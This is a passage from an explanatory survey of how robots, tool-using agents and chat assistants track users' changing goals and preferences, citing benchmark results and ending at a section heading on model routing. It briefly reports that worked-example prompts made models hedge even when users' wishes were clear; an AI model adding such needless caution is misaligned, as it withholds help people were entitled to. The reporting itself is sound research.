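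The mistakes are a harder test, because the robot can misread a slip as a change of recipe. If a cook making a smoothie picks up lettuce by accident and then pours berries into the blender, no subset containing the lettuce fits. The robot then infers another switch, searches the past actions again and can return to the smoothie by disregarding the lettuce. It may therefore correct a false alarm within a few turns.

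Ghose and colleagues also ran the system on a physical robot. The cook began a berry smoothie and changed to a fruit parfait. The robot fetched yogurt and a glass, detected the switch when the cook poured the yogurt into the glass, and then brought oatmeal and added fruit. With Jain and Argall's filter, the robot identified the smoothie but had trouble recognizing the parfait until the last step. This was a demonstration rather than an experiment, because the cook was one of the researchers and took the same revealing action at the same moment in both runs. The cook also described each action aloud, and software matched the words to the robot's list of actions. The robot therefore didn't have to recognize actions by sight, as it would where people can't speak.

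### Switches the robot misses

A robot can miss a switch between similar recipes. If the cook has fetched only yogurt and sugar, those actions fit both a smoothie and a parfait, so they don't reveal a change from one to the other. This does little harm at first, since the robot's general actions serve both dishes. Detection takes longer when the recipes share more steps, much as a statistical detector takes longer when the old and new data are more alike.

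Detecting that a cook has decided to leave out an ingredient is harder. Suppose the cook plans a parfait with fruit, nuts and chocolate, then decides to skip the fruit. Everything the cook does still fits the original recipe, so a robot using the rule never infers a switch and may fetch berries. The robot made a similar mistake in a physical test by Ghose and colleagues in 2026, although the cook's goal never changed. The cook wanted a parfait with nuts and chocolate, but the robot also fetched strawberries and blueberries.

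Recipes outside the bank are a more basic problem. If the cook decides to make an omelette and the bank has no omelette recipe, the robot can only keep switching among the wrong recipes, because its rule doesn't allow for the possibility that none of them fits. People handle this better. According to *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition*, people who see someone move directly towards an unexpected place infer a goal they hadn't considered.

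*General Dynamic Goal Recognition using Goal-Conditioned and Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Elhadad, Morrissey and Mirsky, 2026) reduces the training needed to add goals. Its recognizer reuses or briefly retrains stored policies when it receives a new list of candidate goals. But someone still has to supply the list, and it changes between tasks rather than during one.

Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, have a language model write the list of possible goals and revise it during the task. A person steers a robot arm with a joystick while the model receives a description of the scene. If the person has just opened the oven, the model might propose putting food in it. The system collects many proposals and stops when no more than 5 percent of them have come up only once, a sign that few likely goals are missing. It then updates the probability of each goal based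 on the person's joystick movements. No goal can exceed 95 percent, the same 19-to-1 cap as in the smoothie example. If the movements point away from every proposed goal, the arm returns full control to the person.

Twelve people tried the system. They finished tasks about as often and as quickly as with unaided steering, but spent less time at the joystick, and 11 preferred the system to the three alternatives. A wrong guess does little damage because the arm's own commands make up only a tenth of the movement, whereas a cooking robot that fetches the wrong ingredient uses up a whole turn.

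Turn-taking is another limit of the experiments by Ghose and colleagues. Neither partner can wait, so the robot must act even when it would learn more by watching, and the cook can't pause to think. Real cooks work while their helper works, so a delay of 2 to 5 seconds could make the robot's plan out of date before it moves. In *Event-Driven Proactive Assistive Manipulation with Grounded Vision-Language Planning* (2026), the robot instead acts when it detects that a person has finished doing something with an object.

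### Asking, or being told

When the cook can talk, one question may replace several turns of inference. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, study household robots that decide before each action whether to ask first. They score a robot by

utility = accuracy / (1 + questions per step)

A robot that is right 60 percent of the time without asking scores 0.60. If it asks a question at three steps in ten, it has to be right more than 78 percent of the time to score higher. In tests with simulated homes and people, the robots that asked generally gave more accurate help than one that never did, but those that asked most weren't the most efficient. The score penalizes every question equally, although an interruption is worse for a cook holding a pan of hot oil than for one waiting for water to boil.

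The subsets that Ghose and colleagues track could help the robot decide when to ask such questions. As long as some action is useful for every recipe that still fits, the robot can take that action without asking. Once no such action remains, asking is less disruptive than fetching the wrong ingredient.

Spoken exchanges have worked with real people, though for a different purpose. In *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), 18 participants did household tasks with a robot that could make, accept and refuse requests. The robot completed 50 percentage points more of the tasks than a system that used only a language model. But both partners knew the task from the start, and they used conversation only to settle who would do each step.

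Even a clearly stated goal leaves out many details. Ghose and colleagues (2026) note that a person who asks for oatmeal hasn't said whether to use milk or water, or which toppings to add. They suggest using speech to set the initial probabilities and the person's actions to fill in the details. A spoken goal can also go out of date. If the cook who asked for oatmeal starts the blender, the robot has to decide whether to trust the instruction or the action.

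## Software agents whose users change the task

People give software agents nearly all their goals in words. Such an agent is a language model connected to tools, for example an airline's booking system. It reads a request, calls a tool, reads the result and continues until it judges the task finished. Before then, the user may add a condition, withdraw one or ask for something else entirely.

The model's parameters usually stay fixed during this work. Run and Ding write the policy of such a system as

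π_θ(a | o, C), with θ fixed

where θ stands for the parameters, o for the latest observation and C for the contents of the context window. C holds the user's messages, the agent's own replies and the tool results, and it is the agent's only record of the goal. Even the notes that some assistants keep about a person's tastes have an effect only when software copies them into the window.

An old instruction stays in the context window after the user replaces it. Suppose a customer tells an agent to order four bags of rice and later changes the order to two. The window contains both numbers, and perhaps a total price that the agent worked out for four. Discounting old messages by age, as a bandit learner can discount old rewards, would not help, because the delivery address in the first message is older than the request for four bags and still valid.

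### Instructions that no longer apply

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much replaced or rejected content in the context window lowers accuracy. It used 414 tasks in arithmetic, programming, database queries and tool use, each written in several versions. In one task, the user wants the total price of four bags, which is $300. One version gives all the details in a single message, and another spreads them over several. In two further versions, the user suggests buying two bags instead, then either confirms the change, which makes the right answer $150, or rejects it. Another version adds only remarks that clarify a detail. The table gives the average accuracy of eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5.

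| How the user gives the task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| All in one message | 91.7% |
| Spread over several messages | 55.4% |
| Spread out, with clarifying remarks | 51.0% |
| Spread out, with a change the user confirms | 49.9% |
| Spread out, with a change the user rejects | 47.4% |

Adding a rejected suggestion to a conversation lowers accuracy by 8 points, even though the task stays the same. Harmless clarifications alone cause a little over half of that loss. The rest seems to come from the suggestion, since the new wrong answers often contained the rejected content. Chen and colleagues conclude that models treat anything mentioned in the conversation as still in effect. Always using the latest value would not solve this, because the model would then carry out rejected changes too.

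Conversation length explains little of the loss in performance when users change a task. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, tested this with 125 tasks from their benchmark, IntentFlux. The average score was 0.78 when the model received the final task in one message, 0.73 when many turns of neutral confirmation followed that message, and 0.47 when a conversation with the same number of turns contained changes and withdrawals. The much larger drop between the first two rows of the table has another cause, because there the user gave the task in pieces. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, also found that good results on fully stated tasks don't carry over to conversations in which users reveal, revise or redirect the task.

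Stronger models had the same difficulty. Eight models, among them Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, solved 58 to 64 percent of the IntentFlux tasks completely when they received the final version directly. After a conversation with many changes, they solved 18 to 26 percent.

Many agents replace older messages with a summary to save space. On IntentFlux, two programs that do this scored 0.35 and 0.39, about the same as the 0.37 of a model that read the whole conversation. When a user changes a detail, a summary can keep both the old value and the new one. It can also keep a conclusion after the reason for it no longer applies. If the agent chose a shop because it sells rice in packs of four, the summary may still list that shop after the user no longer wants four bags.

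A separate step that keeps an explicit list of current requirements worked better, raising the score from 0.37 to 0.47. The step deletes replaced requirements and the conclusions that depend on them. When the researchers supplied a perfect list, the score was 0.55, still far below 0.78. The old conversation was still in the context window, which probably explains part of the remaining gap.

Chen and colleagues tried training instead. One copy of a model reads a clean statement of the current task, while a second copy reads the full conversation and learns to match the first copy's probability for each next word. This raised accuracy by about 11 points on average across four models. Once in use, the trained model again adapts only through its context window.

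### Goal changes that the user announces

*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, October 2025) was an early test of agents under changing goals. It has 315 customer-service tasks in banking, retail and air travel. A second language model plays the customer and works through a fixed list of goals, such as proving its identity, reviewing transactions and disputing a charge. The customer moves to the next goal after four messages on the same one, for example, or when the agent asks whether there is anything else. It often announces the change.

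The benchmark counts the turns from a goal change to three events: the agent acknowledges the new goal, makes its first relevant tool call, and achieves the goal. If the customer changes goals at turn 10 and these events come at turns 12, 13 and 15, the recovery times are 2, 3 and 5 turns.

On the newly written airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2 percent of goal changes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.6 percent. To count as recovering, an agent only had to acknowledge the new goal and not transfer the customer to a human. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a higher overall task score than GPT-4o, at 69.9 against 59.5 percent. That score gives partial credit for correct actions, for passing on the right information and for following policy.

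The figure for Gemini is doubtful because, according to the same paper's appendix, the team ran out of credits before it could measure Gemini's recovery on these tasks. On the older airline tasks, the appendix gives 32.1 percent for Gemini, from only 28 goal changes, and 91.6 percent for GPT-4o, so a large gap probably existed.

The appendix also lists how often each agent transferred the customer to a human. For all three models, recoveries and transfers together account for at least 96 percent of the goal changes in every set of tasks with results. The agents therefore almost never ignored an announced change, and the recovery rate mostly reflects how often they transferred the customer. A transfer isn't always a failure to adapt. In the sample conversation that Rana and colleagues print, GPT-4o unlocks a bank card, turns to the disputed charge, gets an error from the bank's system and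 transfers the customer, which doesn't count as a recovery under the definition above.

### Goal changes that the user keeps quiet

When the customer announces a change, the agent has to follow a new instruction but doesn't have to detect anything. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, September 2026) presents Drift-Bench++, a benchmark from ByteDance and the University of Notre Dame. Its simulated user may change the goal during the conversation without mentioning it, and then answers questions according to the new goal.

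The benchmark reuses tasks from WebShop, a simulated online shop, and from the retail and airline parts of τ²-bench, in which an agent serves customers by changing records in a database. Software first turns each task into a list of separate conditions. One WebShop customer wants wide-leg, regular-fit, tummy-control jeans in black, size 3X-Large, for under $20. The goal can then change in four ways:

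- a new condition, such as faux fur
- one condition fewer, such as no particular size
- a different value, such as grey instead of black
- a different task altogether

The software runs every alternative goal in the shop or database to confirm that it has a valid solution. For each task, at least one possible change must alter the right answer. Some changes deliberately leave it the same, because an agent could otherwise learn to abandon its earlier choice after any change.

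The customer's first message also contains a fault, such as a missing detail, a false assumption or an ambiguous word. A language model writes these messages, and each must pass three checks. First, two models, one of which also wrote the message, must independently identify the same fault. A program then confirms that the wording contains what it should and omits what it should. Finally, the software carries out both the true request and the literal one and compares the results. For example, when "options that fit my budget" replaces the $20 limit on the jeans, the number of acceptable purchases rises from 14 to 25, so the omission matters. The checks rejected 31 percent of the messages for WebShop and nearly half of those for the other two settings.

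Each user has limited patience, with a standard budget of 10 units. A question uses 2 units and a rejected proposal uses 4, while browsing the shop uses none. An agent with fewer than 4 units left gets one final attempt. An agent that asks no questions or one question therefore has three attempts. Two or three questions leave two attempts, and four or five leave one. Asking more than one question is worthwhile only if the answers help more than the lost attempts would.

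Goal changes also depend on this budget. When the user's patience falls to a set level, the goal has a 60 percent chance of changing. For the standard user, that level is the full budget, so the goal can change before the agent's first proposal. A question can also make the user reconsider its topic, with a 20 percent chance for the standard user. Such a change uses up one of the scheduled opportunities for change, so agents that ask more questions don't face more changes.

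When a user changes the task without saying so, the agent has no evidence of the change until it asks something or the user rejects a proposal. The delivery robot likewise gets no evidence about the bridge it no longer crosses. In one published retail conversation, the agent repeats an exchange request back to the customer before acting on it. The customer says this isn't the exchange they need and names different items. If the agent had acted immediately, it would have carried out an order the customer no longer wanted.

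Three measures describe how the agent copes with a change that alters the right answer:

- *Staleness* is the share of failed attempts at the task whose final submission would have satisfied the old goal.
- *Reaction* is the number of turns from the last such change to an accepted proposal, counting only successful conversations.
- *Success after a shift* is the average success over all conversations with such a change.

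### What questions gain

The main comparison ran each method three times on the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. "Belief Graph" splits the customer's goal into parts, tracks how uncertain each part is, and asks about the one that matters most. "Memory and verification" keeps a list of current requirements and checks each proposal against it. The "self-evolving" agent does the same and also keeps notes on which questions were useful in earlier conversations.

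| Method | Staleness, WebShop | Success after a shift, WebShop | Success after a shift, retail | Success after a shift, airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 9.7% | 45.9% | 33.3% | 28.7% |
| Plain questions | 8.4% | 48.8% | 56.1% | 40.8% |
| Belief Graph | 4.4% | 40.8% | 46.3% | 31.7% |
| Memory and verification | 8.5% | 52.6% | 61.9% | 39.4% |
| Self-evolving | 8.1% | 53.3% | 60.5% | 36.8% |

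Asking helped most in the retail tasks, where the best method nearly doubled the success rate after a shift. The gains were smaller on WebShop, which gives partial credit for a purchase that meets some of the conditions, and this probably narrows the differences between methods. In the airline tasks, plain questions did as well as any other method, but the ranking there isn't very reliable because there were only 50 original tasks and results varied by several points between runs.

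Belief Graph had the lowest staleness on WebShop and also the lowest success, even lower than the agent that asked nothing. Staleness counts only failures that come from following the old goal. If a customer switches from black jeans to grey, an agent that buys the right jeans in black counts as stale. An agent that buys the wrong size and colour doesn't, because its purchase wouldn't have satisfied the old goal either. An agent can therefore have low staleness because it never learned the old goal. Belief Graph obtained all the missing information in only 14 percent of WebShop conversations, compared with 48 percent for the self-evolving agent.

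Retail has the same problem in reverse. The agent that asked plain questions failed much less often than the one that asked none, but its staleness was higher, at 72.0 percent compared with 65.6 percent, so staleness alone makes asking look harmful. Multiplying each failure rate by its staleness shows that about 44 percent of all conversations with a shift ended in a stale failure without questions, and about 32 percent with them.

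Reaction is also misleading by itself because it ignores failures, so an agent can score well by solving only the conversations in which a quick guess is enough. On WebShop, the agent that never asked took an average of 4.2 turns to succeed after a shift. The self-evolving agent took 10.1, but it spent turns finding out what the customer now wanted and succeeded more often.

Zhang, Chao and colleagues also ran the tests without goal changes. In retail, the agent that asked plain questions then had an overall success rate of 86.9 percent, and the self-evolving agent 86.4 percent. With goal changes, the rates fell to 67.6 and 71.4 percent, so the self-evolving agent had an advantage only when earlier answers could go out of date. The agent that asked no questions fell from 73.4 to 49.9 percent.

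A better model still needed to ask questions. When GPT-5.5 couldn't ask, it succeeded after only 26.6 percent of retail shifts, a lower rate than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. With the self-evolving method, it succeeded after 73.8 percent. On WebShop, however, GPT-5.5 did worse with this method than with plain questions. More of the method's questions concerned something the customer had left out, but it obtained all the missing requirements in only 13 percent of conversations, compared with 20 percent for plain questions.

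The benchmark scores retail tasks leniently, requiring only that the agent complete the actions for the current goal, because an exchange can't always be undone. An agent could therefore exchange the wrong item, learn that the goal had changed, exchange the right one and still succeed, although a real customer would have an unwanted parcel to return. None of the models had special training for these conversations, so the results don't show how well a trained agent could do.

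### Simulated and real users

All these benchmarks use simulated users or scripted messages, so researchers know the true goal at every moment and can repeat a conversation exactly. However, the results depend on how the simulated user behaves. Drift-Bench++ includes five types of user, and the self-evolving agent's success rate on the same retail tasks ranged from 43 percent with an evasive user, which declines half of the questions it could answer, to 78 percent with one that gives two details at a time and has more patience. That 35-point gap is larger than the 22-point gap between the agent that asks no questions and the best method. Two language models could usually tell the five types apart from their messages, which shows that the types differ from each other but not that they resemble real people.

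*Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with human ones on the same tasks. The simulated users were more polite and asked more questions. Testing with them underestimated agents' success with people on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users were especially poor stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

Simulated users may also be too lenient. In an example from *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), a simulated user asks two agents for a YouTube channel package that includes a logo and a banner. The image tool fails for both agents. One still delivers files, while the other delivers only written prompts for making the images, but the simulated user responds to both with similar approval. Drift-Bench++ avoids this particular error because a program, not the simulated user, checks whether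 a purchase or booking meets the goal.

Other simulated users are too passive. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) notes that the simulated users in an influential earlier benchmark don't correct a model's wrong assumptions. A real customer who saw a price for four bags would probably object, so some of the measured loss may come from simulated users not objecting. In one IntentFlux experiment with live tools, the loss disappeared when the simulated user restated the final goal at the end. This suggests that real users could also benefit from restating their goal, though they would need to know that the agent may have lost track.

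To find out whether such problems occur outside simulations, Zhang, Chao and colleagues analyzed 16,596 sessions from ten weeks on an unnamed commercial agent platform. Each session had at least two messages from a person. Two language models from different companies judged whether a later message repaired, revised or changed the original request. Among the sessions on which the judges agreed, 23.7 percent showed some misalignment between what the person had asked for and what they wanted. These sessions took more tool calls and received lower quality scores than comparable ones without misalignment.

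The 23.7 percent covers miscommunication as well as changed goals, so it counts people who forgot to mention a deadline along with people who changed one. The sessions included all four kinds of goal change in the benchmark, so real users change their goals during a task, but the figure doesn't show how often. Outside researchers can't separate the two cases because company policy prevents the release of the sessions.

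## Chat assistants and preferences that have been revised

A software agent's task usually ends within hours, but a chat assistant may help the same person for months. Its software saves notes on what she says about herself for later conversations. By then some notes may be out of date, and she may not have mentioned the change because nothing prompted her to. Many tests of this memory avoid the problem by keeping every preference fixed. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026), a benchmark of remembered preferences, leaves changing preferences to future work.

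In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), Dey, Das and colleagues at Meta and the University of Southern California studied how an assistant should reply when a preference in its notes may no longer hold.

### Three states of evidence, five responses

Dey and colleagues sort the evidence about a preference into three states. A preference is *established* if the user has stated it and not contradicted it since. It is *uncertain* if the evidence is thin or ambiguous, and *revised* if newer evidence overrides what the user said before. The revised state lasts only until the user states the new preference, which then counts as established.

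An assistant can respond in five ways:

- *act* on the preference
- *ask* for information it doesn't have
- *confirm* that the preference still holds before acting on it
- *hedge* by offering options without committing to one
- *recalibrate* by acknowledging the change and dropping the old preference

Beverley, one of the simulated users in the tests, organizes reunions for a university in Coventry and books three-star hotels. In the first session, she wants a room for a cricket weekend. Her preference is established, so a good reply suggests two three-star hotels. In the second, she is planning a reunion and says they might spend more than usual but haven't decided. Her preference is now uncertain, so a good reply asks whether to keep to three stars or consider four. By the third, her preference has moved to four stars, and she asks for a reunion checklist and timeline. A good reply hedges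 by giving a general plan she can adjust, while a bad one budgets for three-star rooms.

The third label is open to dispute because it comes from the plan behind the simulation, and Beverley never mentions four stars in the messages that the paper prints. Someone who read only those messages would probably call the preference uncertain. The verdict on the two replies would be the same, because hedging suits both states.

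Dey and colleagues used 500 dialogues in English, Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi and Indonesian to find out which response suits which state. For each dialogue, three annotators chose between replies that used different responses. The table gives the share of choices each response received.

| State of the preference | Act | Ask | Confirm | Hedge | Recalibrate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 90.4% | 2.4% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 1.2% |
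| Uncertain | 8.5% | 27.0% | 28.4% | 26.6% | 9.5% |
| Revised | 6.2% | 20.0% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 26.2% |

People wanted the assistant to act on established preferences but not on uncertain or revised ones. They had no clear favourite among the alternatives, and even for revised preferences, recalibrating was barely more popular than confirming.

The researchers therefore count several responses as suitable. They tried all 15 ways to split the five responses into a favoured and a less favoured group, and kept the split with the most even spread of choices within each group. Acting is the only suitable response to an established preference. Asking, confirming and hedging suit an uncertain one, and any response except acting suits a revised one.

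### Recognizing a good reply and writing one

The benchmark built on these results has 250 simulated users, 50 for each language. A language model writes each user's biography, plans 10 to 14 chat sessions and decides when preferences will change. It then plays the user, with instructions to reveal changes through concrete details rather than announcements. Three other models judge how clearly each message reveals a preference, and a program combines their judgments with the plan to label the user's state. Each of the 25,006 messages comes with four possible replies, two that suit the user's state and two that don't.

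Dey and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. In one test, the models chose among the four replies. In another, they wrote their own, and language-model judges decided which of the five responses each reply mainly used. In a third, the prompt also named a suitable response. The table gives the average share of suitable replies, with random choice for comparison.

| Test | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
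|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes its own reply | 83.1% | 36.9% | 47.9% |
| Model chooses among four replies | 90.3% | 82.4% | 83.5% |
| Model writes a reply, and the prompt names a suitable response | 96.4% | 93.1% | 94.0% |
| Random choice among the five responses | 20% | 60% | 80% |

The models recognized suitable replies far more often than they wrote them. The gap was about 45 points for uncertain preferences and 36 for revised ones, but its size is hard to interpret because a guess among the four replies is right half the time. For both, the models' own replies did worse than random choice (last row), so the models must have been strongly biased towards one response, which was acting. It dominated 59 percent of replies to uncertain preferences and 52 percent of replies to revised ones. GPT-5.4 did best, with 62 percent of its replies suitable for uncertain preferences and 68 percent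 for revised ones. Qwen3-8B did worst, with 22 and 24 percent.

The third row is evidence that models have trouble choosing the right response rather than carrying it out. When the prompt named a suitable response, the models followed it on 95 percent of turns, and their replies were about equally good in all three states. Simulated users also accepted more of the replies, with acceptance for uncertain preferences rising from 44.4 to 58.7 percent. But they still rejected about four replies in ten, so the choice of response is only part of what makes a reply acceptable.

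Recognition is probably easier because the model can see the mistake in the candidate replies. It can compare a reply that budgets for three-star rooms, which follows the old preference, with one that doesn't. A model that writes its own checklist has no replies to compare.

### Prompts that change the wrong thing

Dey and colleagues tried five ways to improve the models' own replies without training. They described the five responses and when to use each, listed the correct state of every preference, asked the models to reason about the state first, showed them worked examples, or generated five replies and kept the best.

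Worked examples had the largest effect. They raised the share of suitable replies by 3.5 points for uncertain preferences and 4.7 points for revised ones, but lowered it by 3.4 points for established ones. The models had mostly become more cautious, hedging even when the user's wishes were clear. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a phone, reports a similar result. Prompting agents to seek clarification made them ask more questions but didn't help them tell necessary questions from unnecessary ones.

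The list of correct states raised the scores by less than one point. When the prompt included the state, models hardly changed their replies, but when it specified the response, they nearly always complied. Models therefore seem to have trouble working out the right response from the state. Dey and colleagues don't report a prompt that included both the correct states and the rules for responding to them, which would have been the most direct test of this.

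Keeping the best of five replies also gained less than one point. If the five replies to a message had varied independently, about 90 percent of the sets for uncertain preferences would have contained at least one suitable reply (1 − 0.631⁵), so the models probably gave the same kind of reply nearly every time.

The researchers then trained probes on four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a piece of information from the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The probes identified the state of the preference 80.5 percent of the time (33.3 percent by chance) and the model's upcoming response 70.0 percent of the time (20 percent by chance).

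However, the two pieces of information seemed unconnected, since the internal pattern for the state was almost unrelated to the pattern for the response. Erasing the state pattern lowered the share of suitable replies by 0.3 points and strengthening it raised the share by 1.2 points, but neither effect was significant. This fits the result with the list of correct states, where the information was also available and didn't affect the choice. But a probe finds only information in a form it can detect, and Dey and colleagues acknowledge that the state may influence the response through another part of the model.

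### Training the missing step

The same four models then went through reinforcement learning. The basic reward averaged three scores: whether the reply suited the state, whether the simulated user accepted it, and how good it was on a checklist. Dey and colleagues suspected that a model could earn this reward by learning superficial cues in the training conversations, so they added a second term:

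link reward = −D(P ‖ H)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which also determines the detection delay in the bandit problem. P contains the probabilities of the five responses, which a probe reads from the start of the model's reply. H is the row of the first table that contains the annotators' choices for the current state. The reward is highest when P matches H, so the model has to choose its response based on the state within its first few words. The researchers retrained the probe every ten steps because the model's internal patterns changed during training.

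The small models' average share of suitable replies rose from 48.0 percent before training to 55.5 percent with the basic reward and 65.5 percent with the link reward. Without this training, the much larger Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 scored 63 percent and 73 percent, so the small models trained with the link reward scored between them on average.

The link reward also helped the training carry over to new kinds of conversation. Models trained with the basic reward scored 11.5 points lower on the benchmark than on fresh conversations of the kind they had trained on, and the link reward reduced this gap to 6.5 points. It reduced the gap in simulated users' acceptance of replies from 7.5 points to 5.0, the one-third reduction reported in the paper's summary.

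The trained models' scores are averages over all three states, so they don't show whether the models still acted on established preferences or had become more cautious everywhere, as they did when given worked examples. Some improvement was also to be expected, because the training reward included the measure used in the benchmark.

### Judges and planned changes

Language models wrote the conversations, played the users and judged the replies, so errors they share could distort the results. Dey and colleagues checked the benchmark with 15 people, three for each language. They picked a suitable reply from the four in 92 percent of cases. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement with the model judges was 0.78 on which replies were acceptable and 0.71 on which of the five responses a reply used.

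Many replies combine more than one type of response, such as recommending a three-star hotel and then asking whether that is still right. The main results count only the dominant type. Under a lenient rule that accepts any reply with a suitable element, the average rises from 37 to 48 percent for uncertain preferences and from 48 to 55 percent for revised ones. Labelling errors are therefore unlikely to explain the drop from 83 percent. The acceptance scores are less reliable because they come from the simulated user, not a person.

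A larger problem is that the benchmark's changes are planned. A preference jumps from one value to another at a set time, and the topic always comes up in at least three later sessions. Real change is often less tidy. *SPRInG* (Kim and Kim, 2026) compared the earliest fifth of real researchers' abstracts and real shoppers' reviews with later ones. Subject, vocabulary and style moved further from the starting point over time, and by the last fifth the differences were about 2 to 7 times as large as random variation. Kim and Kim don't assume that every difference reflects a change in preference, and an assistant can't assume it either.

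*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) takes preference changes from records of real behaviour instead of planning them, starting with more than a million likes, skips and other actions on social media. It treats a single contradictory action as noise and a repeated pattern as a possible change, and it allows interests tied to a trip or a purchase to expire. To protect privacy, however, it draws each simulated user's data from a pool of about ten people with similar interests, so an apparent change of taste may be a switch from one person's activity to another's.

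### When the user never states the change

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the gap between recognizing a change and acting on it. Each of its 400 simulated users reveals a change indirectly, as when someone who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. The researchers tested whether a model could answer a direct question about the old habit, resist a request that took the habit for granted, and adapt when the user simply asked for something like a commuting plan.

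The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 92 percent of the direct questions correctly when old and new information concerned the same fact, such as where the user lives. In these cases, it adapted its open-ended replies 71 percent of the time and resisted the outdated assumption 30 percent of the time. When the change affected the old habit indirectly, as with the broken leg, these scores fell to 69, 55 and 14 percent. GPT-5.4 averaged 15.7 percent across all tests. The low scores for resisting outdated assumptions may be partly unfair, since a user who says she cycles every day might have recovered.

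One reason for the gap is that an open-ended reply can depend on an outdated fact without stating it. If a user moves from Seattle to Austin and the assistant still suggests weekend activities in Seattle, a program that checks each claim in the list finds nothing wrong, because none of them mentions where she lives. Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, take each fact that has changed and check whether a draft reply still depends on the old version. This raised accuracy on Chao and colleagues' benchmark from 68.6 to 73.6 percent but did not help on a harder set of cases, and it needs about six extra model calls per message.

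In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) found that models can fail even to recognize that a preference has changed. In one example, a woman who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now prefers direct advice, but never says so. The model reads about six months of conversation and chooses among five replies, one of which fits her old preference. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8 percent of 4,245 such questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20 percent expected from guessing. Scores can fall that low because the researchers kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the history, so the reply that looks best without it is usually wrong.

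Changed preferences explain little of this difficulty, since the models averaged 25.1 percent on them and 27.9 percent on unchanged ones. When the models were wrong about a changed preference, they chose the old one 29.2 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected if errors were spread evenly. Most of that excess comes from questions written by one of the three models used to generate them. On questions from the other two, they chose the old preference in 25.7 and 24.6 percent of errors.

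A smaller experiment with newer models better isolates the effect of a changed preference. On 200 questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5 percent and Gemini 4 Argon 63.5 percent with the full history. With only the relevant conversations, they scored 27.0 and 58.0 percent, so the length of the history was not the main obstacle. The scores rose to 49.0 and 69.0 percent when the researchers added one sentence in which the user stated the new preference, so the models had trouble inferring it from the event. Some of the remaining errors come from the questions, since the same two models matched a reply to the intended preference only about 82 percent of the time when they read one reply at a time.

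It is unclear whether an assistant should make such inferences. Li and colleagues also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks. Before a planned event, participants rated six preferences that it might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5 percent of the events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. The figure rises to 45.7 percent with a two-point threshold, but some movement that small is probably the random variation that Keswani and colleagues found when people answered the same question twice. Most participants worked in data annotation or AI training, and nearly all were under 40, so the rate may differ for other people.

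By the stricter measure, an assistant that assumed new preferences after every major event would be wrong more than four times in five. In Dey and colleagues' terms, the event makes the preference uncertain, and the assistant should ask, confirm or hedge. HorizonBench's questions allow none of these, because all five replies act on some preference.

### The side effects of asking

Asking people about their preferences also changes how carefully they read the answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions to make, such as buying a smart lock that could be installed within a week. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences, for example whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. Its answers matched those preferences, but two-thirds of them failed to meet one of the stated requirements,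 such as the one-week deadline.

Participants who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They spent less time reading the answer, 55 seconds on average instead of 81, and accepted 52 percent of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39 percent in the other group. They also accepted more of the correct answers, 76 percent instead of 61, which is partly justified because those answers fitted their preferences better. But they were especially likely to miss mistakes on topics the assistant had asked about, accepting 60 percent of the answers with such a mistake, compared with 43 percent when the mistake concerned something else.

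When an assistant asks about a preference, the user may check its reply less carefully. If an assistant asks Beverley whether she still wants three stars and then books a four-star hotel for the wrong weekend, she may be less likely to notice the date than if it had asked nothing. Dey and colleagues' measures don't capture this effect, because a simulated user's verdict on a reply doesn't show how carefully a person would have checked it.

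## ChatGPT's automatic choice between models

A chat service can also adapt to a message by choosing which of several models answers it, which is called model routing. A router has to choose before there is an answer to judge, whereas a robot with a model library can compare its models' predictions with what just happened.

OpenAI made automatic routing between models the default in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Until then, users picked a model from a menu that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a "very confusing mess", as Goldman reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (2025).

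OpenAI described GPT-5 as a system of models with a router that chose between them. Most questions went to a fast model, gpt-5-main. Harder ones went to gpt-5-thinking, a reasoning model that works through a problem in a long intermediate text before it answers. Each had a smaller "mini" version that took over when a user reached a usage limit. The router based its choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether the answer needed tools, and the user's stated intent, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on when users switched models, how often they preferred a response, and measured correctness.

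The router uses these cues to classify messages in the current conversation, not to detect change. If a user turns from small talk to a tax problem, the next message looks different and the router can react at once, whereas a change detector would first need to accumulate evidence. But some changes don't show in the message, such as the user now being in a hurry or OpenAI having updated the fast model. The router can adapt to these only through further training.

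### Weighing the gain against the cost

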